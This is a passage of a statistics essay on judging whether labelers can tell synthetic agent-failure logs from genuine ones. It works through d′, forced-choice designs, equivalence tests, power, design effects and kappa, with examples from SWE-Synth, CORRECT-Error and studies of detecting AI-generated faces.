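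The calculation also assumes that the impressions from each source follow a normal curve and that both curves are equally wide. Synthetic failures could easily break this assumption. For example, 10% of them might contain an obvious contradiction, such as a question about London with an answer about Manchester, while the rest look exactly like genuine failures. A labeler who catches every contradiction and flips a coin for everything else has H = 50% and F = 45%, so d′ is 0.13. Another who catches the same contradictions but calls 99% of everything else genuine has H = 99% and F = 89.1%, so d′ is 1.09. Both labelers noticed the same things, but their d′ values are far apart because the formula is designed for sources that differ gradually.

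### Sensitivity in the CORRECT-Error study

Yu and colleagues report a hit rate of 42.3% and a false-alarm rate of 47.1% in the text of the CORRECT-Error paper. The z values are −0.194 and −0.073, so sensitivity is −0.194 + 0.073 = −0.12 and the criterion is 0.267 / 2 = 0.13. On these figures, the labelers could barely tell synthetic errors from genuine ones and leaned slightly toward answering "synthetic".

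The two corrected readings of the confusion matrix give very different results.

| Reading of the matrix | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c | Score without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate percentages for each source, as in the text | 47.6% | −0.12 | 0.13 | 48% |
| Labelers called 9 genuine and 2 synthetic trajectories synthetic | 43.5% | −0.80 | −1.36 | 34% |
| Labelers called 2 genuine and 9 synthetic trajectories synthetic | 55.6% | 0.70 | −1.36 | 64% |

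On both corrected readings, labelers' strong tendency to answer "genuine" moved their accuracy closer to 50%. Without that tendency, the same sensitivity would have produced about 34% or 64%, depending on the reading, and neither looks like guessing. These estimates are rough because they depend on only eleven "synthetic" answers and on the assumption about normal curves, which matters most when labelers rarely use one of the answers. But they undermine the argument that accuracy near 50% means labelers saw no difference.

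### Showing one, two or three trajectories

In a two-alternative forced choice, the labeler sees a genuine and a synthetic trajectory together, instead of one at a time, and has to say which is genuine. A general tendency to answer "genuine" can't affect the result, because exactly one of the two is genuine. A labeler might still favor whichever trajectory comes first, so experimenters randomize the order.

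The two formats differ in how many items the labeler sees at once, but papers often confuse them because a labeler who sees one item also has to choose between two answers. Georgeson calls such a one-item test "a yes-no experiment in disguise". For example, in *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed people one face at a time and asked whether it was human or AI-generated, but called this a two-alternative forced choice.

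The same labeler should score higher with pairs than with single items. Φ is the inverse of z and turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. With single items, an unbiased labeler puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. Each average is then d′/2 from the threshold, and the labeler is right with probability Φ(d′/2). With a pair, the labeler picks the trajectory that gives the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions averages d′, with a standard deviation of √2 because both impressions vary. The labeler therefore picks the genuine trajectory with probability Φ(d′/√2).

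For d′ = 0.5, these formulas give an accuracy of 59.9% for single items and 63.8% for pairs. Researchers who want a score near 50% are therefore more likely to get one with single items, even if the labelers are unbiased.

Researchers who study taste and smell often use a triangle test. The taster gets three samples, two of them the same, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so 50% correct would be a clear sign of a difference. But small differences are hard to detect this way. With a d′ of 0.5, tasters would be right only about 36% of the time, because they have to judge which samples are most alike without knowing what kind of difference to look for.

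One advantage of a triangle test for synthetic failures is that labelers don't need to know which source is which. Someone who believes that messy logs are fake could still pick out the one messy log from three. The three runs would have to be attempts at the same task, though, or labelers might pick the odd one out by its topic. The test would also be slow. Annotators needed 27 minutes per log for Who&When, and at that rate a pair would take nearly an hour and a triangle about 80 minutes.

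### Asking how sure labelers are

Confidence ratings are an easier way to get more information from each log. In this invented example, the labeler who called all 100 trajectories genuine might have been surer about some than others.

| Confidence that the trajectory is genuine | Genuine trajectories | Synthetic trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Very sure | 25 | 15 |
| Fairly sure | 15 | 15 |
| Unsure | 10 | 20 |

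Researchers can treat each confidence level as a possible threshold. If only "very sure" counts as "genuine", H is 50% and F is 30%. If "fairly sure" counts too, H is 80% and F is 60%. Plotting H against F for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the ratings don't separate the sources at all and 1 if they separate them perfectly.

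The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen genuine trajectory gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen synthetic one, with ties counting as half. Of the 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible pairs, the genuine trajectory has the higher rating in 1,175 and the ratings are tied in 800, so the area is (1,175 + 400) / 2,500 = 0.63. The labeler had therefore noticed a difference, even though exactly half of their answers were right.

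According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the area under the curve should match the share of correct answers in a two-alternative forced choice, so researchers can estimate how labelers would do with pairs without asking them to do the extra reading. With enough confidence levels, researchers can also tell from the shape of the curve whether labelers' impressions of items from one source vary more than their impressions of items from the other, which they can't tell from a single pair of H and F.

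### Scores below chance

Sensitivity can be negative, as it is for CORRECT-Error's published percentages. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to sampling error or to observers who mix up the answers, for instance by pressing the wrong button. Research on AI-generated faces has found a third cause, in which people notice a real difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Miller and colleagues asked 124 White adults in the US to judge 100 White faces each, half of them real and half generated by StyleGAN2, an image model. Participants called 65.9% of the AI faces human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. The average d′ was −0.49, too far below zero for guessing to be a plausible explanation.

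To find out why, Miller and colleagues had another 610 people rate the faces on 14 attributes, without telling them that any were AI-generated. The AI faces were better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable on average. The people in the first experiment had wrongly taken all three as signs of a real human. A simple classifier that used only the average ratings identified the source of 94% of the faces. So people could see enough to tell the two kinds apart, but they misinterpreted what they saw.

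Later image models have produced the same effect. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested people on StyleGAN3 faces, using both single faces and true pairs. With single faces, two groups with ordinary face-recognition skills had average d′ values of −0.49 and −0.47, and identified only about 30% of the AI faces. A bias toward answering "real" partly explains the low detection rate, but d′ excludes that bias and was still negative.

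Two new groups saw the faces in pairs, where that bias could not affect the result, and picked out the AI face 42% of the time. The formula for pairs predicts about 37% from the single-face results. The difference may come from the new participants or from how the researchers matched the faces, but people scored below chance in both formats.

Gray and colleagues also gave new participants about five minutes of training. They pointed out flaws in a few AI faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and gave feedback on ten practice faces. Ordinary participants then had a d′ of −0.07 with single faces and scored 48% with pairs, neither significantly different from chance. Untrained people had scored reliably below chance on the same images, so there was a visible difference between the AI and real faces, but they misinterpreted it. Training stopped them from misinterpreting it but didn't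 teach them to use it correctly. Anyone who had tested only the trained group might therefore have wrongly concluded that the AI faces were indistinguishable from real ones.

People with exceptional face-recognition skills did better, scoring 64% with pairs after the same training. But Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, reports that many people rely on outdated visual cues, and that highly realistic AI faces fool even people with exceptional skills.

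Labelers of agent failures could make the same kind of mistake by taking the messier logs for fakes. A program trained on examples labeled with their true source would easily learn whether messiness indicates a fake or a genuine log.

### When opposite errors average out to 50%

A mixture of good and backwards judgments can produce a score near chance. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), 109 students read transcripts of someone questioning either a person or a chatbot and judged which it was. They were right 48.6% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

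The average obscures large differences in how often the students recognized each chatbot. They recognized ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 85% of the time, but the most convincing version of GPT-4 only 22% of the time. They called that version human 78% of the time, compared with 58.2% for real people. Calculated from these overall rates, d′ is 1.24 for ELIZA and −0.57 for the best GPT-4 version. An average for a dataset of synthetic failures could obscure similar differences if the dataset combines several generators or types of error, so researchers should also score each one separately.

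In another example, Miller and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Nightingale and Farid (2022), who had concluded that people could not distinguish AI faces from real ones. For White faces, participants called 69.5% of the AI faces human, compared with 52.2% of the real ones. For all other faces, the rates were 50.5% and 51.3%, so the overall result had hidden a clear effect for White faces.

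The same thing can happen with labelers. Suppose genuine failures tend to be messier than synthetic ones, and two labelers notice how messy each log is. One thinks the mess comes from a real system in trouble, and the other thinks it comes from a bad generator.

| Labeler | Genuine called genuine | Synthetic called genuine | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes mess as a sign of a genuine failure | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 |
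| Takes mess as a sign of a synthetic failure | 30% | 70% | 30% | −1.05 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Neither labeler was guessing, but their combined answers look the same as coin flips. The difference shows up only in their individual scores, and switching from accuracy to d′ doesn't change this because their average d′ is also 0.

Real observers split in this way. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, about three quarters of the participants had a negative d′ and about a quarter had a positive one. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026), a conference abstract, describes two studies in which 68 and 101 participants compared faces generated by ChatGPT-4o with real webcam photographs. Most participants were sensitive to the difference, but many of them assigned the faces to the wrong category. Those who were better at recognizing objects in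 general were more likely to choose the right one.

People in Gauthier's second study mistook AI faces for real ones significantly more often than people in her first, even though the faces were the same. The two faces in each pair differed in race and gender in the first study but matched on both in the second. She suggests that matching made the more polished look of the AI faces stand out. Pairing synthetic and genuine failures on the same task could likewise draw attention to a cue that labelers then misread.

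To check whether labelers are reading the same difference in opposite directions, researchers can split each labeler's answers in two and compare the scores. Someone who consistently reads the difference backwards should score below 50% in both halves, whereas a guesser's two scores should be unrelated. This is better than averaging the absolute values of the labelers' d′, because guessing rarely gives a d′ of exactly 0, so that average will be above 0 even if everyone is guessing.

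Splitting by odd- and even-numbered trajectories makes more sense than comparing the first half with the second, because labelers can change their minds about a cue as they go. Many students in Rathi and colleagues' study said they first checked for formality or grammar and later came to see excessive informality and misplaced slang as signs of AI.

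## What a near-chance result can show

Whichever measure researchers choose, they calculate it from a limited number of answers. Suppose a labeler correctly identifies the source of 12 out of 20 trajectories, or 60%. Researchers usually check whether that is better than guessing with a significance test, which gives a p-value, the probability that someone guessing would score at least this far from 50%. Here p is 0.50, far above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the researchers can't rule out guessing. If the labeler had been right about 120 out of 200, also 60%, p would have been below 0.01.

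A nonsignificant result may therefore only mean that the study was small. This gives researchers who hope to find no difference a perverse incentive to collect less data.

Medical researchers have made the same mistake with more at stake. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they studied only 100. That gave the trial only a 5% chance of producing a significant result if one treatment was better by a worthwhile amount. The result wasn't significant, and the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

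That range is a confidence interval, which shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For 12 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 36% to 81%, so the labeler could be guessing or could be right about 80% of the time.

### The 377 judgments in SWE-Synth

In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) report a human study of synthetic software bugs and give all the counts needed to calculate an interval. To make a bug, they remove the body of a function or class from working code and have a language model write it again. They keep the new version if it fails at least one of the program's tests. The model is never told to make a mistake, so its bugs are closer to accidents than to planted errors.

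The study used 200 real bugs from GitHub issues and 200 synthetic ones. Eleven participants with Python experience saw the faulty code, the fix, the error log and a short description of the bug written by another language model. They labeled each bug "Real" or "Synthetic", giving 377 answers in total, about 34 each.

| Source of the bug | Called real | Called synthetic | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
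| Real | 125 | 68 | 64.77% |
| Synthetic | 101 | 83 | 45.11% |

Of the 377 answers, 208 (55.17%) were correct. Pham and colleagues call this "only slightly above random guessing" and conclude that participants found the synthetic bugs hard to tell from real ones. In the abstract of the conference version, *Synthetic Repo-level Bug Dataset for Training Automated Program Repair Models* (2026), they describe the bugs and their fixes as "natural".

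The standard error of a proportion p from n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). For SWE-Synth, it is √(0.5517 × 0.4483 / 377) = 0.0256, or 2.56 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p, from 50.2% to 60.2%.

An exact test against 50% gives a p-value of about 0.05, the conventional threshold. One more correct answer would have lowered it to 0.04, and one fewer would have raised it to 0.06. The evidence is nearly the same in both cases, so it would be silly to report a difference in the first and no difference in the second.

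The participants did better with real bugs mostly because they were biased toward answering "real", which they did 60% of the time. Balanced accuracy was 54.9% (interval 50.0% to 59.9%), and sensitivity (d′) was 0.26.

To get a feeling for these percentages, imagine that labelers recognize the source of some items and guess the rest. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives the formula:

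p(correct) = p(guess) + p(discriminate) × [1 − p(guess)]

Suppose labelers either recognize an item's source or guess, and guesses are right half the time. An accuracy of 55% then means that they recognized 10% of the items and guessed half of the other 90% correctly (10% + 45% = 55%). By this calculation, the SWE-Synth participants recognized the source of about 10% of the bugs, with an interval from almost none to 20%. Real labelers also have hunches, so the 10% expresses the size of a difference rather than a count of bugs they recognized with certainty.

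The study therefore can't show that the bugs were indistinguishable. It also doesn't suggest that they were easy to recognize, since an accuracy of 70% or 80% would be far outside the interval.

### Testing for equivalence

Researchers can show that labelers' true accuracy is close to 50% if they first decide what counts as close, but no amount of data could prove that it is exactly 50%. In an equivalence test, researchers start by assuming that accuracy differs meaningfully from 50%, and the data have to rule that out. A small study is then more likely to fail, which removes the incentive to keep studies small.

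The most common version uses two one-sided tests. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, introduced many psychologists to it, and a statistics textbook chapter, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, works through several examples. For an authenticity test, the steps are:

1. Before collecting any answers, choose an equivalence margin, the largest departure from 50% that would be negligible. With a margin of five points, any true accuracy between 45% and 55% is negligible.
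2. Test whether the data rule out a true accuracy of 45% or less.
3. Test whether they rule out a true accuracy of 55% or more.
4. Conclude that the labelers were equivalent to guessers only if both tests are significant.

Running both tests at a 5% threshold is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because it leaves out 5% on each side, matching each test's threshold.

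SWE-Synth easily passes the first test, because the observed accuracy is (0.5517 − 0.45) / 0.0256 = 4.0 standard errors above the lower limit. The second test requires an accuracy at least 1.645 standard errors below 55%, but the observed accuracy is slightly above 55%. The data therefore fail to show that accuracy is equivalent to chance, though they are barely enough to show that it differs from chance.

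The table compares this result with three invented ones.

| Correct answers | Accuracy | 90% interval | Conclusion with a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 50.0% | 41.8% to 58.2% | Inconclusive |
| 500 of 1,000 | 50.0% | 47.4% to 52.6% | Equivalent to guessing |
| 1,590 of 3,000 | 53.0% | 51.5% to 54.5% | Better than guessing, by a negligible amount |
| 208 of 377 (SWE-Synth) | 55.2% | 51.0% to 59.4% | Borderline evidence of a difference, which may exceed the margin |

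The first study is inconclusive even though its labelers scored exactly 50%. The third study's labelers scored further from 50%, but the study was large enough to show that the difference from 50% was small.

### Choosing and defending the margin

With a margin of ten points instead of five, SWE-Synth would pass. The upper limit would be 60%, and the second test would give a p-value of about 0.03. Anyone who saw the results first could pick the margin that gives the answer they want, so researchers should choose the margin in advance and publish it with the result. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends stating the margin even in the abstract, because a finding of equivalence means little if the margin was wide.

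Researchers also need a reason for the margin they choose. The chapter's best example is a study of whether women's faces become redder during the fertile phase of their cycle, supposedly as a signal to men. Redness did increase, but too little for men to see. The theory required a visible signal, so the smallest visible difference was a natural margin.

Authenticity tests have no such obvious limit, and the right margin depends on how people will use the data. A five-point margin allows labelers to recognize up to one item in ten. That is probably fine if researchers only need varied examples to illustrate a log viewer. But if they want to train a detector, a contradiction in one synthetic trajectory out of ten might be enough for it to learn to spot the contradiction instead of the failure. They could check this by adding an obvious artifact to 2%, 5% or 10% of the synthetic trajectories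 and measuring when the detector gets worse on genuine failures. The largest share that does no harm would then determine the margin.

Researchers also need a lower limit on accuracy. Labelers who mistake messy logs for fakes might be right only 40% of the time, and that result would count as a success for the generator in a one-sided test against 55%.

### How many judgments a study needs

A study's power is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Suppose labelers' true accuracy is 55% and the researchers want an 80% chance of a significant result. Christensen gives a formula based on the normal curve. Adapted to a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is:

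n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the distance from 50%. SWE-Synth had fewer than half the required judgments. If the CORRECT-Error confusion matrix contains about 104 judgments, as its percentages suggest, the CORRECT-Error study had about a one-in-six chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55%.

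Showing equivalence takes slightly more. If labelers really are guessing and the margin is five points, the number of judgments for 80% power is:

n = [0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282) / 0.05]² ≈ 860

The second number is now 1.282 instead of 0.84 because the study can fail on either side, so each side gets half of the 20% risk of failure.

The margin has a large effect on the labeling time required. The hours in this table assume 27 minutes per judgment, the time it took to annotate a log for Who&When.

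| Margin | Share of items labelers could recognize | Judgments needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | about 210 | about 100 hours |
| 5 points | 10% | about 860 | about 390 hours |
| 2.5 points | 5% | about 3,430 | about 1,540 hours |

These numbers are optimistic because they apply only to a perfect generator. If labelers' true accuracy is 52%, well within the five-point margin, a study with 860 judgments has only about a 54% chance of showing equivalence. It would need about 1,720 judgments to bring that chance back to 80%.

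Christensen gives a more extreme example, in which a test with 100 answers is meant to show that people recognize less than a third of the items. The test has a 95.6% chance of success if they recognize none, but only a 37.7% chance if they recognize a fifth, which is still below the limit. Researchers who suspect that their generator leaves a few traces should plan a larger study from the start.

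### Similarity tests in sensory science

Food companies have dealt with this problem for decades. A company that replaces an ingredient may want to know whether customers can tell, and failing to find a difference among a few tasters doesn't show that they can't. Food testing therefore has separate rules for showing that two products differ and for showing that they are similar.

ISO's *Analyse sensorielle* (2021) is the French text of ISO 4120, the international standard for the triangle test, in which people pick the odd one out of three samples. It defines "similar" as close enough to be interchangeable and notes that nobody can prove two products identical. The foreword of the English edition, ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), states that the 2021 version also applies to products other than food and drink.

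To test for similarity, researchers choose the largest acceptable share of discriminators, people who can tell the products apart, and the acceptable risk of missing a larger share. A table then gives the highest number of correct answers at which they may call the products similar. According to ISO, a study usually needs 24 to 30 people to look for a difference, but about 60 to show similarity with equivalent sensitivity.

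The number of people needed rises quickly as the limit on discriminators falls. Under an American standard, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis* (2004), a triangle test with a 5% risk of each kind of error needs 66 people if the limit is 30% discriminators, 147 if it is 20%, and 572 if it is 10%. The standard, which a newer version has replaced, describes a proportion below 25% as small.

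By that guideline, even the top of SWE-Synth's interval, 20%, would be small. But the guideline is for judging whether people notice a difference between products. A detector trained on thousands of synthetic failures might pick up a trace that only a few readers would notice, so researchers who generate failures can't simply adopt its 25% threshold.

The triangle test also requires each product to be homogeneous, so that two cups of the same juice taste the same. ASTM recommends considering another method if people can often distinguish two samples of the same product. These standards are hard to apply directly to agent failures because two genuine failures, even on the same task, can differ from each other as much as either differs from a synthetic one. Researchers can still choose a limit in advance, but their sampling has to account for how much the failures vary.

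### Why judgments are not independent

The sample sizes above assume that each judgment is independent. In practice, a few labelers each judge many items, and some may be consistently better at spotting fakes than others. The fortieth answer from the same person therefore adds less information than the first answer from someone new.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

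Here m is the number of answers per labeler, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the correctness of two answers from the same labeler. The formula comes from adding variances. If each answer has variance σ², the sum of m independent answers has variance mσ². When the answers are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ², so the total variance is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

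With 40 answers per labeler and a correlation ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. Ten labelers would then give 400 answers, which would carry only about as much information as 400 / 2.95 = 136 independent ones. When accuracy is near 50%, even a ρ of 0.05 means that labelers differ a lot, with a standard deviation in true accuracy of √(0.05 × 0.25) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

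Having the same people read more runs soon stops helping. At this correlation, one labeler's answers carry at most as much information as 1/ρ = 20 independent ones, however many runs they read. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, three experts each read 289 runs, for a total of 867 readings, about as many as the equivalence test with a five-point margin requires. If they had been judging where the runs came from, their answers would have counted as only about 56 independent ones.

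Recruiting more labelers and giving each less to read is more efficient. To match 860 independent judgments, researchers would need 64 labelers reading 40 trajectories each, or about 1,140 hours in total. With ten trajectories each, they would need 125 labelers but only about 560 hours.

Nobody has published the correlation for SWE-Synth. If it were 0.05, the design effect for 34 answers per participant would be 2.65, and the 95% interval would widen from 50%–60% to 47%–63%. SWE-Synth would then no longer pass the equivalence test even with a ten-point margin.

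The significance test against 50% is less sensitive to this problem. Christensen explains that if two products are indistinguishable, everyone is guessing, so some people can be better than others only when there is a difference to notice. That is why ISO accepts three evaluations from each of ten people as 30 evaluations in a test for a difference, but not in a test for similarity. Researchers therefore need independent answers most when they want to show that their synthetic data pass.

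Several labelers may also judge the same trajectories. Suppose 40 labelers read the same ten genuine and ten synthetic failures, giving 800 answers. Two of the genuine failures happen to look very strange, and nearly everyone calls them synthetic. Including those two failures would lower the score, and adding another 40 labelers wouldn't correct it. The 800 answers cover only 20 trajectories, which can distort even the test for a difference.

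When both labelers and items recur, researchers should use a model that includes effects for both. A common choice is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of the answer "genuine":

log odds = a + b × source + labeler effect + item effect

The source variable is 1 for genuine trajectories and 0 for synthetic ones, so b measures how much being genuine changes the answers. The labeler effect accounts for some labelers saying "genuine" more often than others, and the item effect accounts for some trajectories looking more genuine than others from the same source. Researchers should also let b vary between labelers, since some may be better at the task or may take a sign of one source as a sign of the other. The interval for b then reflects the uncertainty from sampling both labelers and trajectories.

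A simpler method is enough if each trajectory gets only one answer. Researchers can calculate each labeler's balanced accuracy and base the interval on how much those scores vary. With only three or four labelers, researchers can't learn much about labelers in general from either method, and they should limit their conclusion to the people they tested.

### What a small study can still report

Most researchers probably can't get hundreds of hours of expert reading for a single check on their data, and a small study is still better than none. But reporting an interval requires no extra reading, and it shows readers how precise the result is.

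The labelers for CORRECT-Error spent over 120 hours. At 27 minutes per log, that is enough for about 270 judgments, which would give a 95% interval of plus or minus six points if the judgments were independent. If the labelers scored 50%, the researchers could report that their accuracy was between 44% and 56%. This would rule out a generator whose failures most experts can spot, which is useful to know about a new method. It wouldn't justify the word "indistinguishable", but readers who need a stricter guarantee could see from the interval how much more evidence they need.

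Small studies can also provide stronger evidence when combined, if they publish their counts. Altman and Bland describe an overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five of the trials had found a significant effect, but all 24 together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors had been slow to recognize the benefit because most of the trials individually seemed to have found nothing.

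## What agreement between labelers adds

When several people label the same trajectories, researchers can compare the labelers' answers with each other as well as with the truth. This takes no extra labeling and can help show whether a score near 50% came from guessing. Researchers also cite agreement as evidence that their synthetic failures look genuine, as Yu and colleagues did for CORRECT-Error, but agreement can't support that conclusion without a comparison with genuine failures.

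### Measuring agreement

Suppose two labelers, A and B, judge the same 20 trajectories.

| | B answers "genuine" | B answers "synthetic" |
|---|---|---|
| A answers "genuine" | 8 | 4 |
| A answers "synthetic" | 2 | 6 |

They give the same answer for 14 of the 20, so their percent agreement is 70%. But they would agree on some trajectories even if neither had read anything. A answers "genuine" 60% of the time and B 50% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "genuine" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the trajectories and "synthetic" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which makes 50% in total. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement (Pₑ) from the observed agreement (Pₒ) and divides by the most that the labelers could have gained over chance:

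κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among three or more labelers. For each trajectory, researchers calculate the share of pairs of labelers who gave the same answer, then average over all trajectories. They calculate chance agreement from all the labelers' pooled answers. Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead, and equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It still works if some labelers skip some trajectories.

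The three measures usually give similar results. For A and B, the formula for Fleiss' kappa gives 0.39 and alpha is 0.41. When two labelers answer every item, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, because alpha pools the labelers' answers while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate. James (2026) describes the two as equal in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. These thresholds make sense when researchers want consistent labels. An authenticity test has no target level of agreement, because labelers who agree perfectly could all be right or all be making the same mistake.

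### When one answer dominates

Kappa can be very low even when labelers almost always agree. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but kappa was 0.00. This happens whenever one rater gives every item the same score. If the other rater departs from that score once, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 13/14, so kappa's numerator, the difference between them, is zero. On another attribute, both raters gave all 14 models the same score, so the formula gives 0/0, which the paper also reports as 0.00. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a negative kappa, −0.11, for ratings that matched exactly in 78.6% of cases.

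One proposed fix is Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one answer dominates. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports AC1 alongside kappa and percent agreement, because its annotators judged the vast majority of instances correct and kappa sometimes fell to zero.

AC1 is a poor choice for authenticity tests because labelers may well answer "genuine" by default, and AC1 counts this habit as agreement. Suppose two labelers each answer "genuine" 90% of the time, at random, without reading the logs. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the trajectories. Kappa is 0, as it should be when the answers have nothing to do with the logs. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, which gives (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78. Researchers should report kappa with each labeler's answer rates, so that readers can see whether a low value comes from a few unusual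 answers.

### Reading agreement together with accuracy

Labelers who score near 50% with a kappa near 0 may have been guessing. If they score near 50% but kappa is high, something in the trajectories must have led them to the same answers. They may share a cue that is unrelated to whether an error is synthetic, or one that helps with some trajectories and misleads them about others.

In this invented example, three labelers judge ten trajectories, and all believe that untidy logs are fake. That belief is right for the web tasks, where the generator edited one message and left contradictions, but wrong for the coding tasks, where genuine logs are full of error messages and generated ones are short and clean.

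| Trajectory | Task | Source | Log | Labelers answering "synthetic" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web | Synthetic | Untidy | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Web | Synthetic | Untidy | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Web | Synthetic | Untidy | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Web | Genuine | Tidy | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Web | Genuine | Tidy | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | Coding | Synthetic | Tidy | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Coding | Synthetic | Tidy | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Coding | Genuine | Untidy | 3 | 0 |
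| 9 | Coding | Genuine | Untidy | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | Coding | Genuine | Untidy | 2 | 1 |

The labelers give 15 correct answers out of 30, or 50%. But all three agree on eight of the ten trajectories. On the other two, only one of the three pairs agrees, so average agreement is (8 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 86.7%. They answer "synthetic" 18 times out of 30, which makes chance agreement 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.867 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.72.

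The labelers are right in 14 of 15 answers about web tasks and 1 of 15 about coding tasks, which explains their overall score. If untidiness were unrelated to the source, they would score about 50% on both.

A kappa near 0 is weaker evidence, because labelers who read the same cue in opposite directions can cancel each other out here too. If a large group split evenly over whether untidiness marks an error as genuine or synthetic, kappa would be close to 0 even though nobody guessed.

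In the three main experiments of *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), people judged whether a person or an AI system had written the self-descriptions in job, dating and home-rental profiles. They were right only 50% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance, but they agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.07, significantly above zero). The researchers concluded that participants must have relied on shared but flawed cues.

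Participants in a study by Jakesch and colleagues rightly associated nonsensical and repetitive text with AI. But they were also more suspicious of profiles with grammatical problems, which were 15% less likely to be AI-generated, and they trusted profiles that mentioned family, which were no more likely to be human. People could still see the useful cues. When a separate group marked profiles as nonsensical or repetitive, without being asked who wrote them, a simple rule based on those marks identified the source 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the people who had tried to identify it directly.

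Still, a kappa of 0.07 is small. If participants used both answers about equally often, two of them would have agreed on 53.5% of the profiles instead of the 50% expected by chance. So shared cues explain only a small part of their answers, and the rest could come from guessing or from cues that participants interpreted differently. For example, some participants took grammatical errors as a sign of a poor AI, and others as a sign of a fallible human.

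Raters can make the same kind of judgment well on some items and badly on others. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, a study of economic games, raters saw two decisions and had to say which one came from a language model. They were right 56% of the time for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the model always cooperated and people sometimes didn't. They scored significantly below 50% for a coordination game, and not significantly better than guessing for the other games.

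Labelers can also agree because they recognize the source. In *Judge the Judges* (2019), raters judged whether people or machines had written online reviews. Their agreement was only 0.27, but the majority was right 72.63% of the time. Agreement was far lower than in the ten-trajectory example and accuracy was far higher, so researchers can't infer one from the other.

### Counting how many labelers an item fooled

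Some researchers report the share of synthetic items that at least two labelers judged genuine. This share can be high even if the labelers are guessing. If five labelers each toss a coin, at least two will answer "genuine" about 81% of the time (26 of the 32 equally likely combinations of answers). All five will answer "genuine" only about 3% of the time (1 of 32).

The baseline also depends on the number of labelers and how often they answer "genuine". In this table, labelers answer at random, choosing "genuine" either 50% or 82% of the time. The 82% figure is the overall rate in the CORRECT-Error agreement chart.

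| Labelers | At least two say "genuine" (coin tosses) | All say "genuine" (coin tosses) | At least two say "genuine" (82% rate) | All say "genuine" (82% rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 91% | 55% |
| 4 | 69% | 6% | 98% | 45% |
| 5 | 81% | 3% | over 99% | 37% |

Unanimity is therefore better evidence against coin tossing, but it doesn't rule out labelers who answer "genuine" by default. Three such labelers would produce 91% and 55%, close to the 94.4% and 52.9% that Yu and colleagues report.

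Their chart also has enough data to calculate Fleiss' kappa. Pairs of labelers agreed 69.2% of the time on average. Because 82% of all answers were "genuine", they would have agreed 71.0% of the time by chance, so kappa is about −0.06. Yu and colleagues describe this agreement as strong, but it is no higher than if the labelers had given unrelated answers and chosen "genuine" 82% of the time.

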